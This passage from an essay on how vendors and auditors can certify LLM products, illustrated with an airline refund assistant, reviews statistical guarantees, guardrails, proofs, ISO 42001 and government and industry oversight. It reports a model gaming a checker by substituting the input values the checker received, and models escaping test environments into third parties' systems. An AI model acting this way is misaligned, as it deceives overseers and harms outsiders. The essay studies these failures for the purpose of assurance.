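But the claim would cover only those exact prompts, including the airline's instructions and the refund pages placed in front of each question. If a passenger worded the question differently, or mentioned a sick child first, the model would receive a prompt that nobody had checked. The airline could prevent this by making passengers choose their fare and booking time from a menu, but then ordinary software could look up the refund, and the airline would not need a language model.

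The airline would use a model so that passengers can write whatever they like. For free conversation, it would have to rely on a statistical certificate, which it could obtain even for a model accessible only through an API. It could use Lumos to generate the roughly 3,000 test conversations its promise requires, but the certificate would cover only conversations generated that way, so the airline would still need a sample of real ones.

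## Can a vendor guarantee the product without guaranteeing the model?

A vendor can guarantee some properties of a product even when nobody can guarantee the language model inside it. The vendor treats the model's output as a suggestion and uses ordinary software to control what reaches the customer. The guarantee then depends on that software, which engineers can test exhaustively or prove correct. This works well when a program can calculate the right answer, but much less well when only a person can judge it.

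### An assistant that can only quote

Suppose the airline's lawyers approve 12 numbered refund clauses. The engineers rebuild the assistant so that the model reads a passenger's message and outputs a single number. If the number is between 1 and 12, a short program prints that clause word for word. If the model outputs 0 or anything else, the program passes the passenger to a clerk.

This assistant cannot invent a rule because nothing the model writes reaches a passenger, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the program. The guarantee covers every possible message, including attempts to trick the model into promising a free flight, and it still holds if the vendor changes the model.

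But the model can choose the wrong clause. A woman who bought the cheapest fare last week asks for her money back, and the assistant shows her the clause about full refunds within 24 hours of booking. The clause is accurate, but it doesn't tell her that she can get back only the airport taxes. A man whose father has died sees the clause on cancellations and never learns that he must apply for the bereavement discount before he travels. The assistant would also give wrong answers if the page were out of date.

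The airline therefore still needs a failure rate for the choice of clause, but it can now measure one with little work. Clerks write down the correct clause for each of 3,000 old questions once. A computer can then mark the assistant's choices, so nobody has to read 3,000 replies each time the vendor updates the model. Because the answer is only a number, the airline could also calculate tight bounds on the output probabilities for each question if it ran an open-weight model.

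Giving a model the right text greatly improves its answers, even if the model is small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, asked models for short biographies of little-known people. With the person's Wikipedia page in the prompt, a model with 4 billion weights did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. However, the researchers assumed that the software had already found the right page.

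It is hard to detect when the software has supplied the wrong passage or too little text. Perplexity, which is high when a model assigns its own answer a low probability, is an obvious warning sign to check, but it can mislead when the model has only one passage to work from. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) tested this by giving models one passage per question. In the two worst combinations of model and question set, perplexity was usually lower for answers that the passage did not support. Those answers had the higher perplexity in only 28.5 and 20 per cent of comparisons with supported ones. The 20 per cent figure is imprecise, since only seven of those 100 answers were supported. Supplying a second passage made perplexity a useful warning again.

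*LatentAudit* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal numbers. It easily recognised answers that contradicted the source text, but it tended to miss answers that were only partly supported and shared many words with the text. Refund clauses nearly all contain the same words, so an airline should expect this problem.

### Form without truth

Engineers can force a model to output a number from 0 to 12 with constrained decoding. At each step, software removes every token that would break the required format and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The finished output is certain to fit the format, which might be a menu of options, a date or a form with named fields.

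The same method can make a wrong answer slightly more likely. In the earlier example of a passenger with a cheap ticket, the model began its answer with "No" (correct) with probability 0.80, "Yes" with 0.15 and "Maybe" with 0.05. If the format allows only "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.15/0.95, or 15.8 per cent, because "Maybe" is no longer an option. A menu should therefore always include an option such as "ask a clerk".

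### Withholding uncertain claims

Some passengers need an explanation, not a quotation. The airline could let the model write freely and have software delete the claims most likely to be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to attach a guarantee to this using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. The airline would prepare as follows:

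1. Collect 99 past questions and the assistant's replies. Software splits each reply into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 1.
2. Have clerks mark the wrong claims.
3. For each reply, find the lowest cut-off that removes every error. If the highest-scoring wrong claim scored 0.62, the software must delete everything that scores 0.62 or less. A reply with no errors needs a cut-off of 0.
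4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from smallest to largest and use one of them as the threshold for all future replies.

With *n* past cases and an error target of *α*, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉th smallest cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a target of 10 per cent, 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the airline uses the 90th smallest cut-off.

This works because the next passenger's question can be treated as a hundredth case, with its own cut-off that nobody knows yet. If the question comes from the same source as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. In 90 of those places, the cut-off is no higher than the threshold, so the software deletes every wrong claim. At least 90 per cent of the edited replies will therefore contain no errors.

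Deleting a claim can also create an error. "You'll get a full refund" becomes false for many passengers if the software deletes "but only within 24 hours". Mohri and Hashimoto allow for this by requiring that a reply stay correct at its cut-off and every higher cut-off. If deletions never create errors, the share of correct replies also has an upper limit, which is 91 per cent in this example. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning, in which the remaining claims must also make sense together.

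Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on answers from GPT-4. The share of answers without errors rose from 30 to 80 per cent for biographies, from 78 to 93 per cent for questions people had typed into a search engine, and from 75 to 95 per cent for mathematics problems. The edited answers kept most of their original claims.

Like a benchmark score, the guarantee is an average, in this case over customers. It could hold even if every reply about bereavement fares were wrong, as long as no more than one passenger in ten asked about them.

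It is also an average over the sets of past cases the airline might have collected. A different 99 questions would have produced a different threshold. For about 6 per cent of such sets, fewer than 85 per cent of future replies would be correct, and the airline could not tell from the calculation whether its own set was one of these.

The airline's target of 1 in 1,000 is much harder to reach. The formula needs at least 999 past cases, and with exactly 999 it selects the largest cut-off. A single wrong claim with a score of 0.99 would then make the software delete almost everything from every reply.

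When Chen and colleagues demanded high levels of factuality, many of the edited replies were empty or said nothing useful, yet an empty reply counts as factual under the usual measure. The method can only remove claims, so it cannot replace a wrong deadline with the correct one. It need not require much computation, however. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as general language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

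Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee fails if new questions differ from the calibration cases. After a storm or the launch of a new fare, the clerks would have to collect and mark new replies. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related method and adds that a stricter threshold cannot make up for unreliable scores.

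Replacing the clerks with a model saves time but weakens the guarantee further. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to decide which claims were correct, and warns that systematic errors in those decisions undermine the stated percentage.

### Keeping the assistant on its subject

A passenger might try to use the airline's assistant for tax advice or trick it into writing something that embarrasses the company. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guardrail with a mathematical limit on off-topic answers. OpenAI's reviewers favoured narrow applications in 2020 but had no such limit to rely on.

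The method uses a second, much smaller model, called the guide, which developers train only on text about the permitted subject. The main model writes an answer, and software compares the probabilities the two models assign to it. If the main model's probability is too many times larger than the guide's, the answer is probably off-topic, and the software discards it. The main model may try again up to a fixed number of times, after which the system declines to answer.

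For an answer *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, the software accepts the answer only if

L(*y* given *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*)

where L is the main model's probability, G is the guide's and *k* sets the strictness. With up to *T* attempts, the probability that the system gives the answer *y* is at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*). The guide never sees the prompt, so no prompt can raise this limit, however cleverly an attacker words it.

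In an example from the paper, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on-topic and 0.01 if it is not. Setting *k* to 2 allows a ratio of up to 4 per token. The on-topic answer has a ratio of 2 and passes, while the off-topic answer has a ratio of 10 and fails. If the off-topic answer is ten tokens long and the system makes one attempt, its probability is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion.

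Emde and colleagues tested the method on a medical assistant, using general-knowledge answers as the off-topic examples. To limit the probability of giving each off-topic answer to 1 in 100,000, the system had to reject 15 per cent of good medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent at that limit, and to 47.7 per cent at a limit of 1 in 10 billion.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each off-topic answer separately, so it does not mean that the assistant will stray from its subject in only one conversation in 100,000. There are countless possible off-topic answers, and their small probabilities could add up to a large total. Emde and colleagues explain that adding up the limits for all of them is impractical, so they report the worst case in a finite set of examples.

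An on-topic answer can also be wrong. A tax assistant should tell people that a report is due "once a year", but the guide might accept the same words as an answer to "How often should I shower?" because the question is not part of its input. Emde and colleagues expect that a guide will often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it would accept both "You are due a refund" and "You are not due a refund".

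### Recalculating the answer

A separate program can sometimes check whether an answer is right. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, tried this in five fields where known equations determine the result, including electrical filters, drone rotors and strands of DNA. The model proposes a design, and an ordinary program puts the design's numbers into the equations. The program either certifies the design or reports which requirement the design missed and by how much, so the model can try again. The process can also end with the verdict "impossible" or "unknown".

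The program's certificate can be trusted only if the model cannot change the question. One goal was to verify that two orbiting bodies, with masses 36 and 29 times that of the sun, had a "chirp mass" (a quantity calculated from the two masses) of 50. The true value is 28.1. In one version of the system, the model passed the masses to the program. It often replaced them with a pair whose chirp mass was 50, and the program issued a correct certificate for the wrong bodies. This happened in 10 of 15 trials with goals of this kind.

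Vyas and Stoev prevented it with what they call a structural contract. The program reads the fixed quantities from the goal, the model may set only the quantities that the goal leaves open, and the program calculates the result. They tested both versions on ten achievable and five impossible goals in each field:

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable goals met by the model alone | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
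| Achievable goals certified with the program's help | 44 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Impossible goals falsely certified without the contract | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Impossible goals falsely certified under the contract | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

There were no false certificates in 80 attempts under the contract, including further trials at a higher temperature and with a deliberate fault in the software. As a statistical sample, 80 clean trials would support only an upper limit of about 3.7 per cent on the rate of false certificates. The design is better evidence, because the model cannot write the value that the program certifies. The trials mainly checked that the researchers had built the system correctly.

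The airline could make the same mistake with a refund calculator. If the model gives the calculator a booking time of 23 hours ago when it was really 25, the calculator will correctly work out a refund from the wrong booking time. The engineers should instead take the fare and booking time from the airline's own records. A computer can check the calculator on all of the roughly 26,000 combinations of fare and hours, and the model would only have to identify that the passenger wants a refund.

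The system failed to certify six achievable goals with Gemini. Two attempts timed out, three ended without a verdict, and in one Gemini wrongly labeled the goal impossible. Llama often wrote the corrected value in a sentence instead of sending it back to the program. Vyas and Stoev consider such failures safe because a designer can try again. For the airline, however, a wrong "no refund is due" breaks the specification as much as a wrong promise of money, so its program would have to certify refusals as well as refunds.

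For two of the fields, Vyas and Stoev also wrote simple solvers that used no language model, and these met all 14 targets tried. Where a direct formula exists, the model mainly lets people state the problem in ordinary language. The certificates also depend on the equations, so a drug formulation that satisfies them could still fail in a laboratory if the equations omit forces that matter.

### When the check depends on reading

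Most replies to passengers contain more than a number. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) attaches machine-checked proofs to answers based on documents. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Koomullil gives the example of a medical tool that recommends a drug and reports 95 per cent support for its recommendation. One of its claims is that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug, but the drug label it retrieved contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence does not show the contradiction. Koomullil's system records support and contradiction separately for each claim, and blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight.

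Lean can prove that the system added up the weights correctly and applied the blocking rule, but not that the label contradicts the claim, because a language model makes that judgement. Koomullil calls the provable part computational verification and distinguishes it from semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct. The framework doesn't attempt semantic verification, and it cannot catch a consistent error that matches a corrupted source document.

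In a test on questions about encyclopedia articles, the system caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of sound answers. A simpler method based on textual similarity wrongly blocked 26.6 per cent when set to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the test's hypotheses over several versions before this run, so the result needs repeating on other material.

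The results were weaker for agents that act on a computer's files. Rules checked in Lean blocked 67 per cent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28 per cent for a list of forbidden commands. Koomullil had set a target of 95 per cent. The Lean rules blocked no legitimate deletions, and the proofs were valid, but the rules did not cover the remaining third of the unsafe actions.

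### Proofs about the surrounding software

Proof is most useful for the ordinary software around the model, and language models have made such proofs far easier to write. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it thoroughly.

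Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic researchers worked with the company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that no input could make the program crash.

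According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and the proofs cover 239 places where data enters the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also patched bugs it found. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. That is too much for a person to read, but the program that checks the proofs, Rocq, can process all of it.

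The proofs assume a simplified model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, such as returning a wrong result without crashing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the airline's calculator supports their point. A proof that it never crashes would not reveal that an engineer had typed 48 hours instead of 24.

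Faults can also lie in the supporting software that proved code runs on. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes tested a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about such proofs but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

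These methods suit code and calculation because a programming language has an exact meaning and "does not crash" has an exact definition, so a program can do the checking without interpreting ordinary language. Good advice has no such definition. A passenger may write that her mother is dying and ask whether to book now, when she doesn't know when she will travel. A good reply depends on what she can afford, how flexible she is and which rules she hasn't thought to ask about, and two experienced clerks might advise her differently.

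The airline could have the calculator supply any amount or deadline in such a reply and the model write the rest. But the airline would then have to stop the model from making promises in its part. A filter for numbers would catch "You'll get $600 back" and miss "Don't worry, you'll get it all back". To recognise the second sentence as a promise, the airline would need another language model, which can also be wrong.

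### The cost of refusing

Every method that withholds doubtful answers also withholds some good ones, so whether it is worth using depends on how much an error costs. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 refund conversations a month, and a filter stops 100 wrong answers but also sends 1,500 good ones to clerks, at $3 each. Those unnecessary referrals cost $4,500. If each wrong answer would have cost $5, the filter prevents only $500 of losses, which is less than the referrals cost. But if each would have cost a passenger a $600 bereavement discount, it prevents $60,000 of losses. Koomullil similarly intends proof-carrying certificates for uses in which an error costs roughly ten times as much as a check.

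The software is also most likely to refuse unusual questions, so passengers with simple cancellations get instant replies while those with complicated or distressing cases wait for a clerk. Waiting is better than getting a wrong answer, as long as the airline has enough clerks on the day of a storm.

A vendor can meet any limit on wrong answers by refusing almost everything. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of replies that still contain at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. The airline's promise needs a similar second figure. It could, for example, allow a misstated rule in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 and also require that at least 80 per cent of refund questions be answered without a clerk.

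## What do today's certificates and outside assessments establish?

Even if the airline ran every check described so far, it might struggle to convince a sceptical customer, because it would be vouching for its own product. Several outside bodies now offer certificates and assessments for AI. Most of these examine either how a company manages its work or whether a model could help somebody break into computers or make a weapon. Neither kind would show a passenger how often the assistant misstates the refund rules.

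### Certificates for organisations

The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that was still a draft in 2021. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, calls it "AI's first global trust mark". A certified company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions and monitor performance.

The company chooses its own performance targets. Suppose the airline decides that its assistant may misstate the refund rules in 1 conversation in 20. Its staff check a sample every month, find errors in 1 conversation in 25 and file the result. An auditor might ask how the airline arrived at its limit, but would have no published figure to compare it with. The airline could pass with an error rate 40 times the 1 in 1,000 it wants to promise passengers.

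Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that an independent auditor recertified Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, with zero non-conformities for the second year in a row. The audit covered areas such as governance, risk assessment, data management, human oversight and supplier management. "Zero non-conformities" means that the auditor found no breach of the standard in those areas, but it is easy to misread as evidence of how often Copilot's answers are right, which it does not show.

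Salesforce's ISO 42001 certificates last three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit every year, according to the software company's page *ISO 42001:2023*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its own certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers can rent language models. Those customers are not "automatically certified by association", according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, so an airline that built its assistant on Bedrock would need its own audit to be certified.

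Buyers should also ask to see the AI certificate itself. CEPA names OpenAI among the certified companies, alongside AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and IBM. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists only three audit programmes for its enterprise products. One is SOC 2, an accountants' examination of a service company's controls, and the others are ISO standards for information security and privacy. The AI certificate is not on the list, though OpenAI may have obtained it later or listed it elsewhere.

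### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not audit companies. Private certification bodies do that, and national accreditation bodies check that they are competent and impartial. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI). In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board had already accredited Schellman, the firm that certified AWS. The board belongs to an international forum of accreditation bodies, so other member countries recognise Schellman's certificates.

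Some certificates were issued before the AI-specific standard for certifiers was published. ISO/IEC (2025) released that standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on 7 July 2025. It adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. AWS had received its certificate eight months earlier.

One of these requirements keeps certifiers from auditing their own advice. NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, reproduces the clause in the checklist it uses to examine certifiers, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier may not give a client company-specific advice as a consultant. It may visit before the audit only to determine what the audit will cover and whether the client is ready. A firm that designed the airline's procedure for checking refund answers and then certified it would have a reason to overlook the procedure's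 faults.

ISO/IEC 42006 accreditation covers the auditing of management systems, which involves examining records and interviewing managers. Testing a product takes other skills, such as knowing how to draw a random sample of conversations or trick a chatbot, and the accreditation is weak evidence that a firm has them.

### One certificate, line by line

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software that automates office work, some of it with language models. The certification firm A-LIGN awarded it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in October 2025. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is unusually informative about its scope:

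| Line in the certificate | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The organisation has a management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001 | A-LIGN audited the company's way of working |
| The system supports all AI-based automation products, platforms and solutions delivered to customers | One set of procedures covers many products with very different risks |
| These include prompt-based features in Automation 360 and Process Discovery | Two products have names here, but neither has a version number |
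| They include the company's own models and other vendors' language models, reached through Microsoft, Google and Amazon services | The company's handling of those models is in scope, but A-LIGN does not certify the models |
| They include products based on AI agents | The certificate does not list what the agents may do |
| The company hosts them in cloud accounts that it manages itself | A customer who runs the software elsewhere may be outside the scope |
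| Staff from engineering, product management, support, legal and other teams design, test and maintain them | Auditors could examine the work of all these teams |
| A statement of applicability, version 1.2, sets out which of the standard's controls apply | A buyer needs this second document to know what the auditor checked |
| The certificate runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028, and A-LIGN monitors the company during that time | The company can change its models without needing a new certificate |

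A-LIGN adds that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, and it forbids the company from putting the certification mark on its products. The warning is clear, but a customer who sees only a badge on a sales page will not have read it.

A-LIGN's certificate supplies only one of the seven parts of the airline's claim about its assistant, namely the time period. It gives version numbers only for itself and the statement of applicability, not for the language model, although changing the model would affect customers far more than changing either document.

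The certificate also gives the rules for A-LIGN's own decision as "ISO/IEC 170201-1", apparently a typo for 17021-1. This casts no doubt on the audit, but it shows that certificates can contain typing errors, and few buyers read them closely.

### Schemes that test the product

A few newer schemes assess the product itself. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the company AIUC recently announced a joint offering for AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and includes technical tests of the agent. Assessors repeat these tests every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article by the head of the firm that certified AWS.

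Quarterly testing improves on a yearly audit of procedures. Suppose an update raises the failure rate of the airline's assistant from 0.1 to 1 per cent the day after a test. At 10,000 refund conversations a month, the assistant would give about 270 extra wrong answers before the next quarterly test, compared with about 1,080 over a full year.

The test also has to be large enough. If the assessor tried only 50 conversations, an assistant that fails in 1 per cent of conversations would make no errors 61 per cent of the time. Desai does not mention how many tests AIUC-1 requires or whether the certificate states a failure rate, so a buyer would have to ask for both figures.

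Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026), propose a more formal method. A certification authority writes a plan for checking a stated property of a product. An accredited laboratory carries out the plan, and the authority signs a certificate if the evidence supports the property. The laboratory can examine four things:

- how the developer trained the model
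- how somebody adapted it to its task
- how it responds to prompts
- any file or program it produces

The plan has to branch because a model can meet a requirement in more than one way. In the researchers' example, a model writes deployment files, which tell a group of computers how to run a program. The laboratory tests robustness by asking for a service that stays available when something breaks. If the model's file runs several copies of the service without balancing the load, the laboratory checks that the file sends traffic to them. If the file includes an automatic load balancer, the laboratory checks that it sets a minimum and a maximum number of copies. In one run, the file had 11 copies, a traffic router, a health check every ten seconds and automatic restarts.

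That is good evidence about one file, but the next run might produce a file with no health check, and a buyer would want to know how often that happens. Bena and colleagues do not require the plan to define a population of uses, a maximum failure rate or a confidence level, though an authority could add these to the rules for scoring the evidence.

Their plan can also end in a certificate without any test of the model's responses. In the same example, the laboratory can certify robustness using either evidence about adaptation, responses and the finished file, or evidence about training and adaptation alone. Good training makes robust output more likely, but it is only indirect evidence. For the airline, an authority should make the tests of responses compulsory.

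Bena and colleagues acknowledge that developers of closed models reveal little about how they trained them, and that even a complete training set would be too large to inspect. They also note that "robustness" has at least three meanings in this field: coping with typing errors, resisting deliberate attacks, and producing code that keeps working, so two certificates for "robustness" might have little in common. They tried the scheme on only one application, which assesses the security of cloud systems.

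*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) takes an approach between an audit of the organisation and a test of the product. Assessors interview everybody responsible for a system, then use a scoring guide to rate the process used to build it and the quality of the results. Their report also recommends improvements to the system, which would help a developer. However, ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving clients company-specific advice as consultants, so the assessor who makes these recommendations and the certifier may have to be different people to keep certification impartial.

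### What European law will require

European law may eventually require some vendors to publish an accuracy figure. The AI Act, which existed only in draft in 2021, is now Regulation 2024/1689. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no single minimum accuracy. Article 43 lets providers carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants.

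Providers still have time to prepare, because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding high-risk obligations until 2027 and 2028, according to CEPA. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC did not publish the first technical standard to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act until July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, so it too is mainly about process.

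Once the European Commission formally recognises this standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, using ISO/IEC 42001 for customers around the world and the European standard for European regulators.

The Act now covers general-purpose models, which the Council's 2021 compromise text would have excluded. Their developers have transparency duties, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the Act's code of practice describes situations that call for an independent assessment. Little of this would help the airline's passengers, though. A refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so the airline would not have to declare how accurate it is.

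### Government tests before release

The US government has concentrated on a different danger, that a powerful model could help attackers break into computer systems. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

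Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The government uses this kind of benchmark to find models that are very good at something dangerous, but the airline needs to know whether a model explains refunds correctly. A model too weak to attack anything would never become a covered frontier model, however badly it explained refunds, and a covered model might explain them very well or invent a rule in every tenth conversation. The airline also could not look up the results, because the process is classified.

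The order also leaves gaps in the area it covers. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service point out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline to take part, that officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The government had tested models before the order, under agreements that let NIST receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

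Officials have also gone beyond voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such assessments can therefore affect which models businesses can buy, though they do not help businesses choose a reliable one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies joined Trump in signing a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

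1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
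4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered third parties' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond the test environment. A laboratory that tests a powerful agent therefore needs secure facilities as well as good test questions, which limits how many outside firms can do this safely.

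A company could keep every promise in the accord and still sell a model that often misstates refund rules. The accord's listed risks don't include wrong answers to ordinary customers, and the auditor assesses whether controls are working, not how often the model fails. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so later versions could be more specific.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They write that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, a signatory, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

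Outside experts disagreed about this approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, who led the 2019 work on certifying film-review classifiers, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

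Self-policing sometimes leads a company to act. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But outsiders learned of the decision because OpenAI chose to halt the rollout. They have no comparable way to learn of a risk that a company noticed and decided to accept.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Desai's main complaint is that the accord calls for independent assessors without defining who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, limit the assessment to the easiest questions, and claim to have met the same commitment as a developer that hired a demanding evaluator and gave it full access. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods, and submit their work to outside review.

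She has a commercial interest in this argument, as Fortune disclosed. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and certified AWS and Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the accord. If developers had to hire accredited assessors, Schellman would be better placed than some competitors to win the work. But the gap she describes is real, and people who don't sell audits have criticised it too.

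The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers who opted in would pay a fee into the system. The paper compares this to crash tests and company accounts, where buyers and investors do not have to trust the company's own figures.

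Having a neutral clearinghouse assign auditors would help even if every auditor were honest. Suppose a product is bad and each of five auditors has a 20 per cent chance of missing its faults. If the clearinghouse picks one auditor, the product has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the vendor can try all five and publish only the best report, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent. Requiring vendors to publish every assessment they commission would solve the same problem more cheaply, provided that somebody could enforce the rule.

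The opt-in fee is a weaker part of the plan because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, just as it can decline the government's cyber tests. Garcia and Siegel Singh also exaggerate when they write that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on assessments that companies produce or buy, since NIST's agreements gave government testers access to models from two of the largest developers.

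Financial dependence can compromise an assessor even without bribery or false reporting. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as small organisations that depend financially on the companies they evaluate. An assessor with three clients that pay equally would lose a third of its income if one left over a report it disliked. METR, a non-profit group that tests the abilities of advanced models, receives both access and resources from developers. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test models before release, and the laboratories it works with give it computing credits. METR publishes its findings, but it could not do the same work without that access.

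The article recommends a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding. The institutes could study concerns that security agencies tend to neglect, such as privacy and false information. Even with independent funding, assessors would need the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to inspect the training or the weights, or to see a model before release.

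Developers bring in outside assessors for different reasons. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes some assessments that check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up under a different method. Others are "less about evaluating claims" and mainly provide expertise or extra staff during a busy period of testing. Both kinds are useful, but when a developer announces that third parties tested its model, a buyer should find out which kind took place, because extra staff may never have been asked to challenge the developer's conclusions.

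It is also unclear who checks government assessors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If the threshold or a measurement is wrong, no outside expert could notice. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as a third party. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money, but they would be less independent of the government because they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

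### Whether anyone can do the assessment well

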